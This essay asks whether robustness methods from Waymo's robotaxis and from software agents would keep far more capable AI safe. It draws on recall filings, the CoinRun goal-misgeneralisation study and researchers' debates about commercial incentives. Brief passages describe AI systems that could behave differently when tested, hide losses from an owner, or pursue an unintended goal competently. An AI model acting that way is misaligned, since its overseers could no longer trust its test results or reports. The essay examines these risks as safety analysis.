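# Whether techniques for robust autonomous agents transfer to highly capable future AI

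## What would it mean for a robustness technique to carry over to far more capable AI?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions differ from those it was trained and tested in. Companies that build robotaxis, robots and software agents work hard on it because nobody can fully describe in advance the conditions their products will face. They train on rarer cases, add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, restrict where the system may operate, and give it a harmless fallback for when it cannot cope. Whether the same techniques would keep much more capable AI safe depends on the assumptions behind each one.

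A robotaxi's makers may not have foreseen a particular flooded road or storm, but they can say that the car should stay out of deep water. They can also respond when it makes a mistake. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water, slowed and drove on. The company restricted its cars' use of flood-prone fast roads the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

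An owner might tell a general AI agent to found a company and run it for years. The owner cannot list the situations the agent will meet, and for most of them could not say what the right action is. An owner who already knew would need the agent much less. The company may even end up in a line of business that does not exist yet. The owner has no equivalent of closing a stretch of road, and stopping work halfway through a payroll or a drug trial is not harmless.

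### Robustness, reliability and the edge of the domain

Reliability, which is easily confused with robustness, means doing the same task correctly many times under the conditions the makers had in mind. One AI safety researcher, formerly a physicist at an engineering firm, illustrates the difference with invented figures for a car. It may work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track, but at high speed in cold rain the figure might be 10%, or zero. More laps of the indoor track would give a more precise estimate of how often the car works there, but not of how often it works in the rain.

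The move from track to rain is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, write it as a change from one probability distribution, p₀, to another, p*. They want a system under p* to perform well often, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Machine learning systems tend to fail at both. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence. The paper's running example is a fictional cleaning robot, which might use harsh factory-floor chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap, having never met one before.

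Makers of driverless cars deal with shift partly by avoiding it. They specify where, in what weather, at what speeds and for what tasks the system may operate. The industry calls this the "operational design domain". The standard definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016, covers geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. Under University of York guidance, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot demonstrate enough safety may have to shrink the domain. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), in the L.A. Times, quotes a company post saying that operating responsibly includes "knowing when to stay off the roads", after Waymo temporarily suspended its entire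 San Francisco Bay Area service in November 2026 ahead of forecast storms.

A safe fallback is an action, such as pulling over or handing control to a person, that limits harm when the system cannot cope. The safe state is the condition that this action produces. For cars, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats the SAE definition of a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping can still cause problems, though in one case the result was only a traffic jam. CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* that two stationary Waymos blocked traffic on flooded San Francisco streets during heavy rain a few days before the service was suspended.

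Software agents already use similar methods. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that combine a language model with planning, memory and tools. The safeguards it describes include detectors for unfamiliar inputs, limits on which tools the agent may use, requests for human confirmation when confidence drops, and ways to roll back an action. The agents' work differs from driving and chat because it involves a long series of plans, tool calls and stored notes, in which a small early error can lead to a damaging action later.

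### Failures of competence and failures of aim

A system that meets a distribution shift can lose its competence and get stuck, crash, or do nothing sensible. It can also stay competent but use that competence for something nobody wanted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong destination.

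Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure on purpose. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had apparently learnt whichever was easier. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

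The paper also offers a formal test. Let τ be a record of what the agent does in the new environment. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of that record if it came from a system that optimises a reward function, averaged over many candidate functions, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy with no goal. If the intended reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average, the agent is acting in a goal-directed way but missing the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a small gridworld. For complex agents, one natural version of the calculation is intractable.

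More robust competence would not have helped the CoinRun agent. An agent that can dodge enemies in a wider range of levels arrives at the wrong place more often. Langosco and colleagues list robust capabilities among the preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. An agent that had merely memorised a sequence of moves would fail in a changed level and would not be pursuing any goal there. They add that incompetence causes only accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

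The short note *2-D Robustness* describes this along two axes, capability and alignment, where alignment means the match between the system's objective and the intended one. On this view, more robustness is not always good, since for some systems total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The note acknowledges that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes separately. The usual measure compares performance on the intended task before and after the shift, so it can't distinguish a failure of capability from a failure of alignment.

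In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin in new levels. The training levels had already varied in layout and obstacles, but that variety had built the agent's skill without correcting its goal. More diverse training, an ordinary robustness technique, can therefore correct an agent's goal if someone knows which feature to vary, as the researchers did here because they had deliberately created the problem.

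It is much less clear how often the problem arises without being deliberately induced. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) classes it as a subset of robustness failures and a plausible route to catastrophe from powerful AI, but also notes that many of its examples were constructed deliberately and so carry little information about likelihood. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises the more sceptical point that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with a loss of capability, which makes the two failures hard to tell apart, and that developers are unlikely to release a system that fails so badly. This is a fair point about failures that show up before release, but it gives little reassurance about failures like the one in CoinRun, where the agent behaves well until the coin is moved.

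### Why a superhuman driver is not the hard case

The stakes when a method fails depend on more than the AI's skill at its task. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety distinguished between autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the group judged its risk of loss of control negligible because it would lack generality.

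Loss of control, in that judgement, means that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The superhuman car could kill people in a crash, but that would not be loss of control in this sense. The car acts on the world by steering, braking and accelerating, and getting better at those would not equip it to copy itself to another computer, raise money or persuade an official to do something.

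Systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control. Highly capable future AI would have all three, since it would be general, match or exceed human experts at most tasks, and act with little supervision. This three-way scheme is only a sketch and sets no thresholds, but it affects how much one can infer from the robotaxi record. Driverless cars could become safer for decades without testing whether any method works for a general system, which lacks a car's fixed domain, short list of possible actions and option of stopping at the roadside.

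### What a claim of transfer has to establish

Researchers have nonetheless often treated present and future systems as a single research problem. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They preferred to study practical faults in current machine learning, and expected the same challenges to become more important as capabilities advanced. In 2018 Ortega and Maini divided the field into problems of specification, robustness and assurance (understanding a system and keeping control of it), a scheme summarised in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness into one agenda with monitoring, alignment and the safety of a system's surroundings, and described the struggle with unusual road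 situations as "only a preview" of harder environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases, looking for what the 2016 taxonomy had left out.

A shared agenda does not guarantee that the same solutions will work. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves pointed out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not generalised to software, and they expected software methods not to generalise to machine learning. A method made for today's systems transfers if it still does its job on much more capable ones, and a claim of transfer has to pass three tests.

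One test of whether a robustness technique carries over is whether its assumptions still hold. Importance weighting, a standard correction for distribution shift that Amodei and colleagues discuss, uses labelled examples from the training distribution p₀ to estimate performance under a new distribution p*. It weights each example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose floods make up one training image in 10,000 but one in ten during a stormy week. Each flood image then counts a thousand times, so the estimate depends heavily on a few images. If the training set contains no floods, there are no flood images to reweight. The method also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and warn that it could lead to silent failures.

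A robustness technique's assumptions can still hold for more capable AI while its measured performance is no longer good enough to be useful. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary actions. An agent that takes a hundred actions a day would trigger about one false alarm daily. An agent that takes a hundred thousand would trigger about a thousand, and the people on duty would soon stop reading them.

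A safety method might work well on a highly capable agent even if test results could not establish that it does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to detect when an experimenter was monitoring them, "played dead", and behaved differently afterwards. They also mention the cars that Volkswagen built to get past emissions monitors. In both cases the test records were genuine but did not support the conclusions drawn from them.

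Much of the case for and against transfer turns on six assumptions, which robotaxis meet fairly well and which a general agent might not.

- The operating domain is bounded. Even on roads this is a strain: a stop sign may be tilted, hidden, printed on a shirt or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. But a road remains a road, whereas an agent that runs a company goes wherever the business goes.
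- Somebody can write down what good behaviour is and check the system against it. Programmers can hard-code a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues say that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, and they doubt that it is feasible for an agent in charge of a power grid.
- A safe fallback is available. For a robot that is carrying a heavy box, to cease all action may be anything but passive.
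- The supervisor is able to judge. People cannot check an agent's risky actions if there are too many of them or they come too fast. If the agent refers only some of its actions to a person, everything depends on how well it picks them, and the person may in any case know less about the matter than the agent does.
- Failures are recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground leaves time for a rescue, and Waymo could apply its interim flood remedy to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the incident. Other mistakes put a system, or the people around it, in a state from which there is no way back, and then the lesson comes too late to use.
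- The system behaves the same when its makers test it as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, threatens this assumption directly, since a developer who observes good behaviour can no longer tell whether the test itself produced it.

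## How do robotaxis handle situations their makers did not foresee?

Waymo is the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and it often has to explain their failures to a regulator. Its record therefore shows fairly well what each of the ordinary methods for making agents robust contributes and where it fails.

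### The layers and what they assume

Waymo starts by limiting where its cars go. In November 2026 it offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but had opened freeways in only five of them, as Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It launched in Denver in September and, according to the L.A. Times, was still testing its cars in snow two months later. Such restrictions work if the company can identify a dangerous condition in advance and can tell from a map or a forecast when a car is about to meet it. That is easy with snow in Denver, but may not be when a road crew moves its cones overnight.

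Within the permitted domain, Waymo trains its software on invented situations as well as real ones. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how, before taking passengers onto freeways, Waymo generated synthetic scenarios and then varied the car's behaviour, the actions of other road users and the surrounding conditions. Mileage also helps, because a fleet that covers millions of miles a week regularly meets events that are rare for one driver, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. This approach assumes that the feature that matters in the next strange event is one that somebody thought to vary, like the coin's position in CoinRun, or one that the fleet has already met.

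The cars also compare a detailed map, made in advance, with what their cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) detect. This overlap protects a car as long as the sources fail for different reasons. Glare that ruins a camera image, for example, may not affect a laser measurement. Roadworks are difficult because they make the map wrong, so the car has to depend on how its software interprets displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains. The software that processes data from all the sensors can also miss things. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect thin or nearly stationary objects such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

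Next, the car has to detect that it can't handle a scene. If it does, it can slow down, stop, pull over or send a question to a person. It does none of these things when its software misreads a row of cones with high confidence. Using stopping as a fallback also assumes that a stationary car is a small hazard that other traffic can get around.

The people at the other end are what Waymo calls "fleet response" agents. They answer questions from the driving software when it meets a particular difficulty, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes. Waymo presents this as extra context for uncommon situations, and cites an independent audit which found that the practice conforms to industry standards. Remote help requires that questions arrive a few at a time and that the car can afford to wait for the answer. On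 a fast road it often can't. (Whether the helper understands the situation better than the machine is rarely in doubt with a traffic jam, though it would be with a more capable system.)

Finally, when one car fails, Waymo can change the software in all of them. After the crashes with chains and gates, it released an update in November 2024, and all 1,212 affected vehicles had it by late December, months before the formal recall. A robotaxi "recall" is usually a remote software update like this one. This approach works only if the first failure does tolerable damage, the company learns of it, and the fix also covers the next variant of the failure.

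### The record on ordinary streets

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That is about three serious crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. The figures have been steady. In May, when its data covered 170 million miles, Waymo said its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The latest pedestrian figure, a 93% reduction, is about the same ratio.

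To compare Waymo with human drivers, Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes the company must report to NHTSA, which include even minor contact, by miles driven. For human drivers they use police crash records and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and weight the result towards the districts where Waymo drives most. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for that. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The local weighting matters a good deal because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are close together, at 0.67 and 0.56.

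Waymo's own staff did this work, but outsiders have been able to check it. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo also releases the list of crashes behind its current figures. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

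This is strong evidence, but only about crashes on surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, compared with a benchmark that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to show a statistically significant difference. To match the police data, the researchers count only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle. The total therefore excludes cases where a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, drives through roadworks or holds up an ambulance without being hit. In June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides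 are uneventful. That could be true even if CNN's findings are correct.

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis sets a much stricter standard in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). He writes that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, and that AI components cannot currently achieve this. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, their three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles come to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly twenty times Sifakis's limit. On the same assumption, the rate for human drivers is about 400 times the limit. The calculation understates the cars' failure rate because it counts only failures that ended in a serious crash, and most of Waymo's known failures in 2026 did not.

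### Flooded roads

On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected floodwater, drove on and was swept away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars tended to "slow but not stop" for a potentially impassable flooded lane. The car's sensors worked and it recognized the danger, but it chose the wrong fallback. Slowing down is a reasonable response to most doubtful things on a 40-mph road, but not to deep water, so a list of safe fallbacks is useful only if the car also has a good rule for choosing among them.

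Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone fast roads through weather controls and map changes, but it did not claim that this corrected that choice, and it was still working on a final fix. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta in May, after the company had sent out its update. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that footage showed water almost up to the headlights of one car there, and that Waymo suspended service in six cities.

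On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the city's mayor. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that remote staff tried and failed for half an hour before moving one passenger's car into the right-hand lane. Waymo paused the whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m., and the following week it withdrew the cars before the next storm arrived. Between April and November, its flood restrictions grew from certain fast roads at certain times to an entire metropolitan area.

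### Closed lanes, before and after the repair

Freeway roadworks are a better test of whether a fleet-wide repair holds, because the filings date both the failures and the fixes. Waymo describes the events from April to June in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Wilkins (2026) quotes the November filing, 26E086, in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
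|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into active roadworks in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | | Sent new software to every driverless car; began to reopen freeways on 25 June |
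| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Changed its operations on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Withdrew from freeways nationwide, after a ban in California |

The failure recurred after the June fix. Every Waymo capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June, but from October Waymo's cars were again entering closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the November incidents came after corrective actions that followed the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they held back traffic on Interstate 280.

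The June repair may have helped. It addressed the two faults to which Waymo had traced the earlier entries. The software sometimes failed to recognise roadworks, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the closed lane. The update also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote staff more scope to help there. The autumn entries may have had a different cause. Waymo's published safety figures leave freeways out, so outsiders cannot use them to work out whether entries per mile fell. Still, Waymo had thirteen recorded examples, a diagnosis and the ability to update every car, yet its repair did not cover the cones its cars met in the autumn. Even the targeted restriction of 6 November failed within three days. Waymo then ended the problem, for the time being, by taking its cars off freeways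 altogether.

Waymo's cars have also mishandled school buses on ordinary streets. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded away its stop arm, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of cars passing its buses, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after the company said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

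Waymo's other November recall involved a police officer's hand signals. Like the one for closed lanes, it appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 8 May, officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the way ahead looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo finished sending out a fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

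With both the bus and the officer, a car could respond correctly at first and then abandon the response too early. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it stops for a school bus or a raised hand. To catch this sort of failure, engineers have to test how long the right behaviour lasts and under what interruptions. The relevant durations and interruptions are harder to list in advance than the kinds of object a car might meet.

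### When many cars stop at once

When one robotaxi pulls over safely, other vehicles can follow it and get stuck. In April 2024, a Waymo pulled out of the traffic lane and stopped in a coned-off area of a San Francisco freeway ramp. Other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it into the closed road. Six Waymos got stuck there, and the company told The San Francisco Standard that it took 30 minutes to clear the lanes (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024).

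The power cut of 20 December 2025 caused the same kind of failure across San Francisco. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars' software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as a careful human driver would, but sometimes the car asks a remote worker to confirm before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a burst and staff fell behind, as Waymo acknowledged in a statement that Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, reproduced. Some cars put on their hazard lights and failed to cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and human drivers had to steer around them, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

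The remote desk could have enough staff for any normal day and still fail on this one, as some invented figures show. Suppose each of 500 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average five cars need help at once, and the chance that more than fifteen do is less than one in ten thousand, so fifteen staff are enough. If one event affects the whole city and raises each car's chance of needing help to 30%, about 150 cars will need help at once. The desk can serve only a tenth of those cars, even though each is following the same sensible rule as before.

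The stopped cars caused problems for people who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi. At least three Waymos directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut, according to an account of a city hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so crews who needed a car moved were delayed by the same backlog that had left it there. Robotaxis also blocked each other, and Stanford CIS argues that a system that treats each car independently may struggle to untangle them, since one car may have to move before another can.

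During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later announced an update that would let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. If the cars ask for help less often, the queue of requests should be shorter, but nobody will check some crossings that a person would have checked before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often those checks caught mistakes. Waymo said the outage had exposed limits in processes from its early deployment phase, according to IoT Insider. Having cars ask first works well enough for a small fleet, but Waymo did not discover that it had outgrown this approach until the blackout. The Chinese company Baidu had a similar problem in April 2026, when at least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, Semafor reported.

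### How much of the robustness is restriction and repair?

The comparison largely rules out easy driving as the explanation for Waymo's low crash rate, because it uses the human rate for the same districts, and driving in dense parts of San Francisco is not easy. Weather is a more plausible source of bias. If Waymo parks its cars during storms while people keep driving, the human rate includes crashes during storms and Waymo's does not. The method doesn't adjust for this, though a few stormy days a year could hardly account for an 82% reduction. Inside its domain, the software is very good at avoiding crashes, including when a pedestrian appears suddenly or another driver runs a red light.

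Waymo relied much less on the software in situations it had not prepared the cars for. Its immediate response to nearly every failure of 2026 was to stop driving somewhere, first on fast roads that might flood, then on freeways, then in whole cities during bad weather, then on freeways again. The great advantage of these restrictions was that Waymo could impose them within hours, without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. Because people had other ways to travel, the restrictions mostly led to lost fares and inconvenienced passengers.

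Restriction also gave Waymo time to make repairs, which depended on failures that engineers could learn from without serious harm. The San Antonio car was empty, and the crashes with chains and gates were slow and injured nobody. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn led to a collision or an injury, but this was partly luck, since workers were present in some of the zones that Waymo's cars had entered during the year. The closed-lane and school-bus problems recurred even after engineers had studied them and updated every car.

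A company that runs a general agent on its own computers could update every instance at once, as Waymo does, but it could not update copies of a model whose weights other people have downloaded. Copying Waymo's restriction would be harder, because the developer would need to know which of the agent's tasks were dangerous and be able to withdraw the agent from them before the damage was done.

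## Will companies make advanced AI robust because unreliable products do not sell?

Waymo repaired its recalled cars partly because a robotaxi company that strands people in floodwater loses passengers and permits. Optimists expect the same commercial pressure to make far more capable AI robust. In their view, a developer whose agent deletes files or pays the wrong supplier loses customers, so it invests in robustness. It invests more as customers hand over bigger jobs, since each mistake then costs those customers more, and rivals copy whatever works. A company such as Aligned AI can even try to sell alignment methods as a product. By the time highly capable AI arrives, the industry would have methods it has already tested and engineers who know how to use them.

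Commercial pressure will make advanced AI robust only if customers notice the failures that matter and the methods that fix today's failures also work on stronger systems. Waymo's passengers notice when a car drives into a flood, but an agent that runs a company might hide losses from its owner for years.

### Five optimists and their conditions

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were fairly optimistic about advanced AI: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020) reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect AI to improve gradually. Shah, Gleave and Christiano also expected developers to fix problems as they came up. Bergal remarked that economists or sociologists might judge such claims better than safety researchers can.

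In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah estimated a chance of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (those who give great weight to the far future) did nothing more to prevent it. He called the figure extremely rough and gave it before allowing for other researchers' opinions. It covers only the risk from AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, not other ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe. It also depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. According to his own summary in the Alignment Newsletter, he put the chance of doom at 70% if capabilities jumped suddenly, though with much less confidence.

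Shah's main reason was that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that cause extinction, and that developers will learn from the smaller failures instead of just patching the symptoms. He gave the example of fairness, where much research followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime. He also thought that developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. Racing would give a company slightly more power over the future but also slightly raise the risk of extinction, and he thought the gain was not worth the risk. He would worry more if some developers did not believe in the risk, or if racing a little harder could bring a decisive advantage.

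Christiano estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could reduce this loss to 5%. His estimate measures lost value rather than the probability of extinction, so it doesn't simply confirm Shah's 90%. Hanson, who expected AI to take something like centuries, thought that perhaps a hundred people should watch the problem while everyone else saved their effort until there was a concrete design to work on. His advice to wait depended on that timeline, which now looks far too long.

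Gleave was the least confident that commercial incentives would make advanced AI robust. He thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results, and he doubted they would put much effort into reliability until they faced strong commercial or other outside pressure. He said driverless cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that their risks are very obvious. If he is right, their safety record is a poor guide to products whose dangers are hard to see.

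By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, he still expected to see many problems coming. But Shah did not take much comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because his original worry was about AI whose reasoning people cannot follow or check, and current systems are not like that. So a company could sell reliable agents for years without having to solve the problem its later products will pose.

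### Critch's one out of ten

The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew a more radical conclusion from the commercial incentives. In 2020 he scored ten research areas on how much they help with "existential safety", which means preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He described the scores as entirely subjective.

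| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Low neglect means that industry will do the work anyway, so one more researcher adds little. Low helpfulness is a separate claim, that the work would not reduce the risk much, whoever did it. A vaccine, for example, can attract plenty of money and still save millions of lives. Shah's summary of Critch's post gave companies' incentives as the main reason for the 1/10 on helpfulness, but Critch used them to explain why the area is not neglected. He gave two other reasons for the 1/10: companies will mostly use progress in robustness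 to deploy more AI sooner, and people in the field seldom think hard about society and human values, which leaves them collectively blind to the consequences of what they help to build.

A commenter on the post disputed the claim about faster release, disagreeing with Critch about how companies decide when to launch. In Critch's view, the decision depends almost entirely on reliability. A company launches when reliability reaches some level X, so better research brings the launch forward without making the product more reliable than X. The commenter thought it more plausible that companies add up several qualities and launch when, for instance, reliability plus speed reaches a total Y. Suppose Y is 10 and a product would have launched with 5 points for each. If research adds 2 points of reliability, the company can launch with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed, so the product is more reliable,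 though it may also come out earlier.

Robotaxis are closer to Critch's model, since a city is unlikely to accept a service that often hits people, even if it is fast. Companies released chatbots while they still regularly made things up, because people found them useful anyway, which is closer to the commenter's model. If general agents also sell despite being unreliable, robustness research should make them somewhat safer at launch, and 1/10 looks too low.

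Critch's own case for studying robustness also fits badly with the score. If people delegate a million tasks to AI systems, and any one of them could end in disaster, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each to be even 55% sure that all of them go well, since 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times because it was safe the first thousand, when the setting keeps changing. He calls this a question about robustness to new conditions and gives it as the main reason to learn about the field. The commenter replied that answering it is basically the field's goal. Critch could still object that existing research makes little progress towards the answer, but that would differ from the two objections he gave.

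Shah replied that he and Critch might agree on how strong the incentives were, but he was much more optimistic than Critch about governance and did not rank the technical problem as far below it as Critch did. The incentives were the main reason he estimated the risk as low as 10%. Someone can believe that companies will do most of the necessary work and still think a 10% chance of catastrophe is a good reason to do more.

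### Would a carmaker pay for the right tool?

Companies might spend heavily on robustness but address the wrong failures. Christiano, despite his relative optimism, argued in a later post that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to make their models extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by such models would turn against alignment itself.

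Stephen Casper of MIT accepted this but argued that the two kinds of work overlap. Making driverless cars work well would take better techniques for robustness, reliability and handling anomalies, and Casper found it very hard to imagine such progress without developing tools that researchers could adapt to higher-stakes problems. Christiano had himself written that applying alignment techniques to existing systems could ground the research.

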